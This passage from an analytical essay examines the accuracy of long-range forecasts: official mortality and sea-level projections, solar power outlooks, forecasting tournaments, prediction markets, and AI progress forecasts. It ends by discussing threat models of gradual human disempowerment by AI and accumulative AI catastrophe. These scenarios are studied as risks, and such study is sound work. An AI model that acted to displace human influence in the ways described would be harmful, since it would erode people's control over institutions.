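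Giving more people the vote can also worry creditors. Dasgupta and Ziblatt examined 26 countries between 1800 and 1920 and found that government borrowing costs rose after large extensions of the right to vote and stayed higher for decades. Kalyanpur explains that the reforms shifted power from wealthy people who cared about repayment to poorer voters who cared about it less. Higher borrowing costs can therefore reflect an expansion of democracy rather than political decay.

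Low spreads can therefore coexist with serious harm to citizens, and investors who accept them may not be making a mistake. This objection is strongest where the government has little debt or a ruler has firm control. It is weaker where institutional decay leads to hidden borrowing, because those debts eventually threaten creditors too. Even there, the spread would measure only the damage that reaches creditors.

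## Official and expert projections compared with what happened

Nobody can say exactly how wrong investors were about Hungarian bonds, because the right spread is unknown. Projections by government statisticians and scientific panels are easier to check because they give numbers for specific dates, some of which have passed. These forecasters also study their subject full time and have no clients who might withdraw money, so inattention and short horizons can't explain most of their mistakes.

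### British life expectancy

Two official projections of British life expectancy, made about thirty years apart for almost the same date, were wrong in opposite directions. The older projection, from a 1985 base, appears in Hansard's *Life expectancy* (1988), a written answer to Parliament. The newer one, from a 2014 base, is by the Office for National Statistics (ONS). ONS (2026) gives the actual figures for 2024.

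| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1985-based projection for 2024–25 | 75.2 years | 80.3 years |
| 2014-based projection for 2025 | 81.9 years | 85.1 years |
| Actual, 2024 | 79.4 years | 83.3 years |

The older projection of men's life expectancy was about 4.2 years too low after four decades, while the newer one was about 2.5 years too high after one. The older projection was one of a long series that were too low. ONS found that official projections since 1971 were, after twenty years, too low by an average of 2.5 years for men and 1.5 years for women.

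Assuming a return to a long-run rate can produce both errors. ONS projects the yearly percentage fall in death rates by moving it gradually from the recent rate to a long-run rate over 25 years. In the 2014-based projection, the long-run rate was 1.2% at most ages, roughly the average over the previous hundred years.

Suppose death rates have recently been falling by 2% a year, and a statistician projects a steady slowdown to 1.2%.

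| What happens to the improvement rate | Fall in death rates over 25 years |
|---|---|
| Slows steadily from 2% to 1.2%, as projected | 33% |
| Stays at 2% | 40% |
| Drops to 0.5% at once | 12% |

The projection assumes that fast improvement will slow gradually, so it is too pessimistic if improvement stays fast and too optimistic if improvement suddenly slows.

In Britain, the fall in death rates sped up for decades and then slowed. *Mortality Projections in the United Kingdom* (Gallop, 2008) reports that death rates for men in England and Wales fell by 0.5% a year in the 1960s, 1.2% in the 1970s, 1.8% in the 1980s and 2.3% from 1991 to 2004. The average since 1911 was 1.1%, so anyone who expected a return to that average would have been wrong for decades. From about 2011, improvement slowed sharply. *Calibrating tomorrow* (2026), from the Government Actuary's Department, explains that doctors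 had already made many of the easier gains against heart disease and stroke, while dementia became more prominent. Pressure on health and care services after the financial crisis probably contributed too, according to the same report.

Hansard doesn't give the improvement rate behind the 1985-based projection, but the figures imply a marked slowdown. Men's life expectancy rose by about 0.21 years annually between 1971 and 1984, while the projection implied a rise of only 0.09 years annually over the next forty years. Trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of change, would have given 79.8 years for men and 84.8 for women, both closer to the actual figures than the official projections were.

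That success owed a lot to luck. Life expectancy rose faster than the old trend for almost thirty years and then barely rose for ten, so the two errors largely cancelled out. Extrapolating the trend from 2014 would have given about 82.2 years for men in 2025, which is slightly less accurate than the official projection, and neither method predicted the slowdown.

ONS was also slow to revise its assumption. Improvement stayed below 1.2% for more than ten years before ONS cut the long-run rate to 1.1%, according to the Government Actuary's Department's *2022-based population projections*. There is a case for this caution, since one bad decade should have little effect on a hundred-year average. But the statisticians also had strong reason to get the rate right, because public service pension promises are worth about £1.3 trillion, and *Calibrating tomorrow* notes that a small change in the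 assumed rate can shift that by billions.

The overestimate also hid a harm. *Why were there 231 707 more deaths than expected in England* compares deaths between 2010 and 2018 with official projections made in 2010, and links the excess partly to cuts in health and social care. But the count assumes the projection was correct, so some of the "extra" deaths may reflect a projection that was too optimistic.

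Fertility projections have been wrong more persistently. The ONS has usually assumed birth rates would recover within a few years, and its projections for fifteen years ahead have been too high by an average of 0.2 children per woman. The Social Market Foundation notes that the 2016-based projection put fertility in 2023 at 1.79 children per woman, when the actual figure was about 1.41–1.45. Assuming the recent trend will continue hasn't always worked here either. The 1965-based projection was too high because it assumed the baby boom would last, according to the OBR's *The evolution of population projections since 1955*.

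### Sea level: a good total with a bad component

In 2013, Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argued in *Climate change prediction* that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and so demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for a reassuring one. Fear of attack from climate sceptics may add to their caution.

Much of the evidence Brysse and colleagues presented concerned the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year. Satellites measured a rise of 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. Summer sea ice in the Arctic also shrank much faster than climate models had simulated. But they acknowledged that the IPCC's first report, in 1990, had overestimated both warming and sea-level rise, and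 that the temperature projections in the next three reports were broadly right.

In 2025, Törnqvist and colleagues compared the IPCC's 1996 projections with a longer record, thirty years of satellite measurements. According to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*, the IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 cm, and about 9 cm occurred. The projection was close, and better than the one the IPCC made five years later.

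The projected contribution from melting ice sheets, however, was more than 2 cm too low. Since the projected total was only about 1 cm too low, the other contributions together must have been about 1 cm too high. Similarly, by 2013, the 1975-based British population projections had overestimated births by 3 million and deaths by almost 3 million, so the two errors nearly cancelled.

Forecasters can't rely on errors continuing to cancel out. The yearly rise in sea level has doubled over the thirty years, and of all its causes, the loss of ice from the ice sheets could speed up most. In 1996 scientists knew little about how warm ocean water could destabilize Antarctic ice from below.

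*Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (Garner, Weiss and colleagues, 2018) collects 74 studies published since 1983 and shows how the IPCC's projected range for sea-level rise by the end of the century changed.

| IPCC report | Projected rise | How the IPCC arrived at the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 0.31–1.10 m | Assumed that the large ice sheets would stay stable |
| 1996 | 0.13–0.94 m | Expected less warming than in 1990 |
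| 2001 | 0.09–0.88 m | Left out changes in the flow of West Antarctic ice |
| 2007 | 0.18–0.59 m | Left out faster ice flow in Greenland and West Antarctica |
| 2013 | 0.26–0.82 m | Included some faster ice flow, but not the instability of ice resting on the seabed |

The ranges are not strictly comparable. The 2013 range, for example, was given at least a 66% chance of containing the true value, while the 2007 range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Even so, the top of the range fell by almost half between 1990 and 2007, shortly before evidence of ice loss led scientists to raise their estimates. In 2021 the IPCC said it could not rule out a sea-level rise approaching 2 m by 2100 if emissions are very high (RealClimate 2021).

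Checks on the IPCC's 2013 sea-level projections have had mixed results. *Ice Sheet Loss from Greenland and Antarctica Track Worst-case IPCC AR5 Projections* (Landrigan, Imdieke and Pearson) summarizes a study which found that the ice sheets raised the sea by 12.3 mm between 2007 and 2017, in line with the IPCC's most pessimistic figures. But *A comparison between regional sea-level projections and observations* (Camargo) found good agreement across 96% of the ocean, and regional projections of the rise due to added water tended to be too high. The added water comes from glaciers and land as well as the ice sheets, which may explain part of the difference.

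"Least drama" describes the ice-sheet projections of the 1990s and 2000s well, but not the temperature projections or the 1996 projection of total sea-level rise. Nobody will be able to tell from observations for decades whether the IPCC also gave too little weight to a rise of 2 m.

### How panels lose the extremes

For high-emissions scenarios, individual studies have mostly given higher upper estimates than the IPCC. Garner and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the IPCC has to reach consensus.

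Suppose ten scientists each estimate the chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre this century. Seven say 2% and three say 30%, so the median is 2% but the average is about 10%. All ten will sign only the statement that the rise will probably be less than a metre. An engineer who reads that statement won't learn that three of them see a serious danger. This hardly matters for a beach path, but the difference between a 2% and a 10% chance could decide where to build a coastal nuclear power station.

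Expert panels can leave extreme outcomes out of their projections even when their members agree. In 2007 the IPCC wrote that ice might flow faster and that this could greatly increase sea-level rise, but left the effect out of its main range because it could not put a reliable number on it. Anyone who used only that range was in effect assuming that the extra contribution would be zero. Garner and colleagues note that people tend to drop such caveats when they quote the numbers. Brysse and colleagues give a similar example from frozen Arctic soils, which hold more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. At the time of their paper, no IPCC projection had included the extra warming that would occur as these soils thawed.

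A "likely" range that runs from the 17th to the 83rd percentile leaves out the worst 17% of outcomes, which may cause most of the damage.

The three worried scientists may have misunderstood how ice breaks up, in which case 2% was a better forecast than the average would have been. But a reader who sees all ten estimates can at least tell that experts disagree.

The British mortality projections suggest that panels resist change in general, not only alarming change. ONS consults outside experts too, and in 2014 most of them wanted a long-run improvement rate of 1.2% or higher, just as actual improvement was falling below 1.2%. ONS kept the rate at 1.1% for its latest projections, because it changes assumptions only with strong justification and its experts had not provided enough. Its caution led it to keep the more optimistic figure. But it widened the range around that figure, raising the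 improvement rate in its high life expectancy scenario from 1.5% to 1.9%.

### Solar power

Forecasters have underestimated good developments as well as harms, and the growth of solar power is an example. In 2009, the world had about 23 gigawatts (GW) of solar capacity, and the reference scenario in that year's *World Energy Outlook* from the International Energy Agency had capacity reaching 244 GW by 2030. The world passed that level in 2016, fourteen years early, and had more than 1,800 GW by the end of 2024. Even Greenpeace, which campaigns for renewable energy, had projected only 921 GW by 2030.

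The IEA's scenario implied growth of about 12% a year, while actual growth averaged about 34%. Put another way, the scenario required an average of 10.5 GW of new capacity a year, and the world was already installing more than that in 2010. Later editions started from the new, higher level, but their main scenarios repeatedly had yearly installations levelling off or rising only slowly. The result resembles the straight-line guesses of Schonger and Sele's students, although the IEA had computers and detailed models. (Statistical models of falling costs did better than experts, as a later section on corrections describes.)

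The IEA replies that its scenarios show what would follow from a given set of government policies and are not forecasts. Many governments later did more for solar power than they had promised in 2009. This is a fair defence of any single edition, because a scenario that holds policy fixed will be too low if policy becomes more generous. The defence is less convincing after a decade of projections that were too low, because solar panels also became cheaper much faster than the IEA had assumed, and buyers respond to lower prices even if policy stays the same.

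ONS also says that its population projections are not forecasts. Mayhew counters in *A new method of projecting populations* that governments treat them as forecasts when they plan spending. Mayhew also cites Keilman's finding that official demographic forecasts in 14 European countries had not become more accurate over 25 years.

For years, official forecasters underestimated how long people would live and how fast cheap solar power would spread. Both developments are benefits, so these errors are evidence against the idea that people ignore slow harms in particular. A better explanation for these cases is that forecasters expected fast change to slow soon. Such forecasts will be too low while fast change continues, whether the change is welcome or not.

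### Famines that never came

Some forecasters have made the opposite mistake. Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), William and Paul Paddock advised the United States to stop sending food to countries they considered beyond saving, including India.

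Famines in Ethiopia, Bangladesh and Cambodia killed a few million people in the 1970s, roughly a hundredth of the number Ehrlich had predicted. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 as farmers planted new high-yielding varieties.

Ehrlich was right that the population would keep growing. It doubled from 3.5 billion in 1968 to 7 billion in 2011, although the growth rate has fallen from a peak of about 2% a year in the late 1960s to less than 1% today. His mistake was to assume that food production could not keep up. A forecaster can predict a slow trend correctly and still be badly wrong about the harm it will cause, because people adapt.

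A warning that proves wrong because people acted on it shouldn't count against the forecaster. That excuse doesn't help much here, because plant breeders had been working on the new wheat in Mexico since the 1940s, long before the book appeared.

### Which forecasts people remember

People now routinely cite the famines Ehrlich predicted to argue against warnings about slow risks, and the IEA's solar scenarios to argue against cautious experts. Open Philanthropy found that most arguments about long-range forecasting rely on a few such cases, with people who think it is possible listing forecasts that look prescient and skeptics listing ones that failed badly.

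Memory can badly distort how often expert warnings seem to come true. Suppose experts issue 100 warnings about slow harms, and 10 come true. Decades later, people remember eight of the ten successes and only the four most embarrassing failures. They would wrongly believe that two-thirds of the warnings came true. Someone who remembered only the four failures would wrongly conclude that such warnings are worthless. Neither could tell from these examples whether the experts were overconfident, because that depends on the probabilities the experts gave. If they had put the chance of each harm at 10%, the 100 warnings would have been well calibrated.

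The best protection against a skewed selection is to score every forecast in a series, including the unremarkable ones, as ONS did with its projections since 1971. Brysse and colleagues relied on a handful of earlier evaluations, some of which used much of the same data, and acknowledged that these covered only a small share of all climate projections. Many forecasts are never checked. Open Philanthropy found no sign that the organizers of even the most prominent long-range forecasting exercises had gone back to check their accuracy.

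The result of scoring a whole series of projections still depends on which series was chosen. Solar power is famous among energy analysts because the projections were so far below what was built. An analyst who chose nuclear power would find errors in the other direction. In the mid-1970s the International Atomic Energy Agency expected the world to have several thousand gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, and the actual figure was about 350.

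## Forecasting tournaments and prediction platforms scored against outcomes

Official projections seldom include probabilities, so readers can see how far off they were but not whether the forecasters were too confident. In a forecasting tournament, the organizers ask many people for probabilities on the same questions and decide in advance what will count as a yes or a no. But a tournament about slow risks takes decades to score, and very few researchers have waited that long.

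### Bombs and borders, 1988 to 2022

Tetlock and colleagues have one of the few records of forecasts made 25 years ahead. In 1988 and 1997 they asked specialists in world politics how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked about changes to national borders, whether through secession, war or negotiation. They could not score the last answers until 2022.

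Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Four of the 1988 group and eleven of the 1997 group were experts on nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997 group were experts on border disputes. They spent about a minute on each country and had to choose from eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. Tetlock and colleagues had not expected anyone to forecast skillfully 25 years ahead, so the long-range questions were a sideline to a larger project.

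The questions covered countries where a change was at least plausible. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both rounds, so there were five changes in 42 questions, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. Borders changed in 9 of 40 cases, or 23%.

| 25-year forecasts | Average forecast where the change happened | Average forecast where it didn't | Brier score |
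|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 72% | 9% | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 52% | 13% | 0.08 |
| Borders, experts | 37% | 14% | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 41% | 14% | 0.15 |

Someone who forecast the base rate for every country would have scored 0.10 on nuclear weapons and 0.17 on borders. That is a demanding benchmark, because nobody could have known the base rates in advance. Both groups beat it on both topics, so these forecasters had some foresight 25 years ahead.

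Expertise improved forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons but not about changes to borders. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that scientists understand what it takes to build a bomb much better than political scientists understand what makes a country break up. The nuclear experts overestimated the risk less than other forecasters did. When they put the chance of a country getting nuclear weapons above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. Tetlock and colleagues had expected experts to exaggerate the dangers they study, because alarm makes a specialist's knowledge seem more valuable.

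Over 25 years, the nuclear forecasts were too high by an average of 6 percentage points, and the border forecasts were too low by 3. The border forecasts were also too low at 5 and 10 years. Tetlock and colleagues describe only the 5-year shortfall as statistically significant, but their margin of error for all forecasters at 25 years runs from 1 to 5 points too low, which also excludes zero.

Neither error is strong evidence about how people judge slow risks, because a single event could have changed the result. Tetlock and colleagues considered which other countries might plausibly have built a bomb and judged that only Iran came reasonably close. If Iran had tested a weapon by 2013, the base rate would have been 7 in 42, or 17%, and nearly all of the overestimate would have disappeared.

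These variables are also slow only in that they rarely change. A nuclear test happens on a particular day and quickly becomes widely known. The study is therefore better evidence about forecasting rare events than about forecasting gradual changes such as the decline of Hungary's courts.

### Raising a forecast as the period gets longer

Because the same people gave forecasts for three periods, Tetlock and colleagues could check whether they compounded the risk correctly. If the chance of a change stays the same in every five-year period, the forecasts should rise like this:

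| Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 50% | 75% | 97% |

On average, the forecasters raised their estimates by 4 percentage points between the 5-year and 10-year forecasts, and by another 8 points between the 10-year and 25-year forecasts. Their answers were closer to compounding than to addition. But most of those who started at 10% or higher gave longer-range forecasts below what the compounding formula implied, as one would expect if they anchored on their first answer. The nuclear experts, who were also the most accurate group, came closest to the formula.

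The rounding makes this test unreliable for small risks. Forecasters who thought a probability was closer to zero than to 10% had to write zero, and 65% of all the answers were zeros. Someone who believed that a country had a 4% chance of going nuclear within five years would write 0% for that period. Over 25 years the risk compounds to 18%, so they would write 20%. Their reasoning would be sound, but a researcher who compounded the written five-year answer would expect 0% for 25 years too.

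The formula also assumes a constant risk, but borders did not change at a constant rate. Four changed in the first five years, one in the next five and four in the last fifteen. If 10% of the remaining borders had changed every five years, as in the first period, about 16 of the 40 would have changed by 2022 instead of nine. Tetlock and colleagues doubt that changes in the risk explain why forecasters fell short of the formula. But some disputes were much more dangerous than others. Once the most dangerous ones have led to border changes, the calmer ones are left, so the average probability of a change across the whole group should rise more slowly than the formula implies, even if each country's own risk is constant. Applying the formula to every border forecast would not necessarily have made the forecasts more accurate.

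In 1997 the same people also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The nuclear experts said 11% within 25 years and 40% within 100. Compounding 11% over four 25-year periods gives 37%, close to their 100-year forecast. The others said 18% and 42%, but compounding 18% gives 55%. Nobody had used a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022, so the experts' lower 25-year forecast scored better, but a single use would have reversed the ranking. The 100-year forecasts resolve in 2097.

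### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

A much larger tournament began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 people to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a strong record on short-range questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the results for the first 38 questions to resolve.

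Both groups underestimated AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

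Even a good forecaster will sometimes see a 10% event happen, so these forecasts should be judged by how unlikely it was that all four events would happen. If the results had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would imply a combined chance of about 1 in 32,000. But better language models improved all four results, so they were clearly related. If one breakthrough was enough to produce them all, the combined chance could have been as high as 2.3%. The superforecasters were badly wrong about the pace of AI, but their error was closer to one large mistake than to four independent ones.

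Forecasters made the opposite mistake about climate technology and overestimated its progress. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecast was 0.60 million among experts and 0.32 million among superforecasters.

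Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. These results therefore don't support a general rule that technology moves faster than people think.

Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two very simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or slow-moving quantities that kept moving in the same way. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" method, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

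A good short-term record is a poor reason to trust a forecast of "no change" for a slow risk. Like always forecasting no flood, it looks excellent over short periods and does worst over long ones. Extrapolating the trend at least allows for a gradual change to continue.

(Accuracy on the 38 questions had almost no correlation with people's views on the risk of human extinction and other long-run dangers, which nobody can score yet.)

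### The record on AI progress since then

People who expected fast AI progress have done better on technical questions. Around the start of 2025, AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast measures of AI for the end of that year. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, helped score the answers.

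| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

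The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with one clear overestimate and two underestimates. Revenue was the biggest surprise, partly because the survey gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew almost fivefold, so their forecasts would have been too low even with the correct starting figure. They understood that growth would compound, unlike the Swiss students who projected the disease in a straight line, but they chose too low a rate.

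They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high", which it did. According to Epoch AI, many had not expected the models to give much practical help to people without expert training.

*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reviewed a wider set of forecasts covering the following 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

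The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of these in September 2026. Todd had expected faster progress than most people, but had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

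Forecasts of AI's programming ability were also far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score 60% or more by 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. According to Todd, the best score was already 53% at the end of 2025.

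Todd gives two reasons why the forecasts were too slow. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, but Todd wasn't sure the faster trend would last, so many of the forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. The statisticians who projected British life expectancy had also expected fast improvement to slow down. Second, Todd had misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% doubles the score, and a similar step from 10% would take it to 20%, but it is easy to see the rise as a gain of only two points and expect 12%.

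Todd chose which forecasts to review and had argued since early 2025 that AI might advance very quickly, so the sample is not neutral. The errors are also correlated, because anyone who underestimated the acceleration would have been wrong about mathematics, programming and revenue at once. If progress had slowed over the same 18 months, the cautious superforecasters would have looked right on every question.

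There is much less evidence about how well people forecast AI's effects on society, and it doesn't show the same pattern. Respondents to the AI Digest survey overestimated public concern about technology. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by late 2026, and they were right. Forecasting gradual disempowerment requires predicting both how capable AI will be and how quickly institutions will hand over decisions to it, and someone who predicted every benchmark correctly could still be wrong about the speed of that handover.

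### The price of waiting ten years

Prediction markets let people bet on such questions, but their prices are harder to interpret for questions that resolve further in the future. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. If the price is 20 cents, the buyer puts in 20 cents and a seller who bets against the event puts in the other 80. The exchange holds the dollar until the question resolves, then pays it to the winner.

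Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in exactly ten years, everyone knows this, and traders can earn 4% a year in a savings account. A buyer and a seller together put up a dollar, which goes to the buyer in ten years if the event happens and to the seller if it doesn't. A dollar in ten years is worth 1/1.04^10 today, or about 68 cents. The buyer has a 10% chance of getting it, so should pay no more than 0.10 × 68 cents, or about 7 cents. The seller has a 90% chance, so should put in no more than 0.90 × 68 cents, or about 61 cents, and needs a buyer who will pay the other 39 cents.

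Nobody who cares only about money would trade at a price between 7 and 39 cents, even though the true probability is 10%. If some enthusiasts push the price up to 20 cents, a well-informed trader can see that it is twice what it should be. A trader who bets against the event puts in 80 cents and gets back 90 cents on average after ten years, a return of about 1.2% a year. The savings account would turn the same 80 cents into $1.18 with no risk, so the trader leaves the money in the bank and the price stays at 20 cents.

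The range of prices that nobody has a reason to correct widens with time:

| Years until a 10% event resolves | Most a buyer should pay | Least a seller should accept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.6 cents | 13.5 cents |
| 3 | 8.9 cents | 20 cents |
| 10 | 6.8 cents | 39 cents |
| 25 | 3.8 cents | 66 cents |

Most of each range lies above 10 cents, so unlikely events in the distant future can easily stay overpriced. In spring 2025, traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, put the chance that Jesus Christ would return that year at about 3%. With nine months left and interest at 4%, even a seller who was certain that this would not happen needed a price of about 3 cents to make the bet worthwhile.

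For likely events, the price can instead be too low. If something has a 90% chance of happening in ten years, a buyer should pay at most 61 cents, so the price can stay far below 90 cents. A market could therefore overstate a small risk of disaster and understate the probability of a slow change that is almost certain. Neither error would be evidence that traders had misjudged the probability.

A trader can profit before the ten years are up only if other people correct their mistake early and the price moves in the trader's favor. The fund that bet against the overpriced shares ran into trouble because that correction didn't come early.

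Exchanges can fix much of the problem by paying interest on the money they hold. Kalshi, a US exchange, began paying interest on open positions in 2024. Polymarket introduced a 4% yearly reward in 2025, but only for selected long-dated contracts. If savings accounts pay 4% and an exchange pays both sides the same rate, neither side loses interest by waiting, so buyers and sellers in the example will both accept 10 cents. If the exchange pays 3%, the range is still about 9 to 20 cents. How to interpret a long-dated price therefore depends on interest rates and on whether that contract earned interest at the time.

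### Few distant questions have resolved

On Metaculus, forecasters compete for points instead of money, so they don't forgo interest on their money while they wait for a question to resolve. But the platform opened in 2015, so hardly any of its ten-year forecasts have resolved, and it can't score a 25-year forecast before 2040. Its good record on shorter questions doesn't show how well its users judge risks that take decades to unfold.

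A researcher scoring long-range forecasts has to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, including those that resolved early. Suppose that in 2016 a platform asked whether each of 100 events would happen by 2036, and forecasters correctly gave each one a 20% chance. By 2026, about ten of the events would have happened, and those questions would have resolved as yes. The other 90 would still be open. A researcher who scored only the resolved questions would find that every event given a 20% chance had happened, and would wrongly conclude that forecasters had badly underestimated the chances.

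Some of the AI record has this weakness. The Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament was which year AI would win gold, so it would still be open if AI had not yet won. Similarly, in the mathematics survey, a forecast of 2054 could be proved too late at any time before then, but could not be proved too early until 2054. Early results will therefore contain too many cases of unexpectedly fast progress, though this doesn't excuse the superforecasters' 2.3%.

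Combining questions with very different time spans can also mislead. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions on four platforms, with forecasts made from hours to years ahead. Events happened about as often as forecast, although there were consistent errors in some of the most consequential areas. This is good evidence that the platforms are well calibrated overall. But if 99% of a platform's questions resolve within a year, its average could look excellent even if every ten-year forecast were far too low.

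The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. It includes the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, which is closer to a slow social change than a benchmark score is. University of Waterloo's *The tournament* describes another project, begun in 2022, in which experts, superforecasters and members of the public forecast health, war, the economy and the climate one, two and twenty years ahead. The first twenty-year forecasts resolve in 2042.

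AI systems may soon make most long-range forecasts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary tournament questions, but that researchers still need to find out how quickly this skill fades as questions become less ordinary. AI can answer far more questions than a team of superforecasters, at much lower cost, but nobody can score today's 25-year forecasts until 2051.

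## What experts and forecasting crowds say about AI disempowerment

Most published forecasts of AI catastrophe are about how many people will die. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, need not kill anyone. People could live longer and grow richer while their wishes have less and less influence. Very few forecasters have answered a question about this loss of influence.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

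Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Newspapers, churches and political movements need people to create and pass on their ideas. This gives people leverage, because workers can strike, customers can shop elsewhere and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd.

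AI could remove that leverage one task at a time. A firm replaces workers where AI is cheaper or better, and later lets the AI make managers' decisions too. Its competitors have to follow or lose business. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in everyday chatbot use, predicts that people will compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, and only later with AI working alone. A translator who refuses to use AI may lose clients to one who uses it, so work can shift to AI without anyone forcing the change.

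In culture, AI produces more of the news, music and conversation that people take in, so human taste has less influence over which ideas survive. Ideas that are bad for people may then spread more easily.

The change in the state is easiest to see in its budget. A hypothetical country taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%. AI triples its output but halves total wages, and the government starts paying citizens $30 billion a year to make up for the lost wages.

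| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Output | $100 billion | $300 billion |
| Wages | $60 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax on wages | $18 billion | $9 billion |
| Tax on profits | $8 billion | $54 billion |
| Share of tax revenue from wages | 69% | 14% |
| Wages after tax, plus government payments | $42 billion | $51 billion |

Citizens have more money than before. But taxes on wages used to provide most of the government's revenue and now provide a seventh of it, so a general strike is a much weaker threat. If AI also does the work of the police and the civil service, citizens have few ways to stop the government from cutting their payments.

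When people lose influence in one area, they are less able to resist losing it in others. People with lower wages have less money to campaign for stricter AI laws. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has a reason to protect them. If AI shapes what people read, fewer people may object. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, argued in an August 2025 interview with Wiblin that people could lose control in this way even if every AI did exactly what it was told.

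The profits in the example still belong to someone, though. If human shareholders stay in charge, AI will have moved power from many people to a few, which is bad for most citizens but not a loss for humanity as a whole. More speculatively, Kulveit and colleagues expect even the powerful to lose control eventually, because they too will have to hand decisions to AI to stay competitive.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a similar path with a more violent ending. In its "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller harms from AI weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In an example scenario set in 2040, fake content has made public debate nearly impossible, criminals use hacked household devices to attack power grids, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.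 Society could have coped with any one of these problems, but together they leave it too fragile to survive a shock it would once have withstood.

The two accounts would look very different to a forecaster because Kasirzadeh's collapse would have a date and probably a death toll, while Kulveit's version might have neither. Even with Kasirzadeh's collapse, people might blame the final shock instead of the years of damage before it.

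### Would people fight back?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that both accounts treat the public as onlookers and include only feedback loops that make things worse. In these accounts, for example, workers lose their jobs and then their political influence, but they don't strike, riot or vote for a party that promises to restrict AI. Jedlička also doubts that AI will spread in much the same way everywhere, since the United States, China and the European Union have very different institutions.

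New technology has often provoked organized resistance. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811–1812, and farm workers smashed threshing machines in the early 1830s. In 2023, the Writers Guild of America went on strike, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers AI now threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organize. Jedlička can imagine two hostile camps forming, one of people whose livelihoods depend on AI and one of people who have lost out to it.

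Predictions of disempowerment could also turn out wrong because enough people act on them. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to change how it develops, possibly before the technology arrives.

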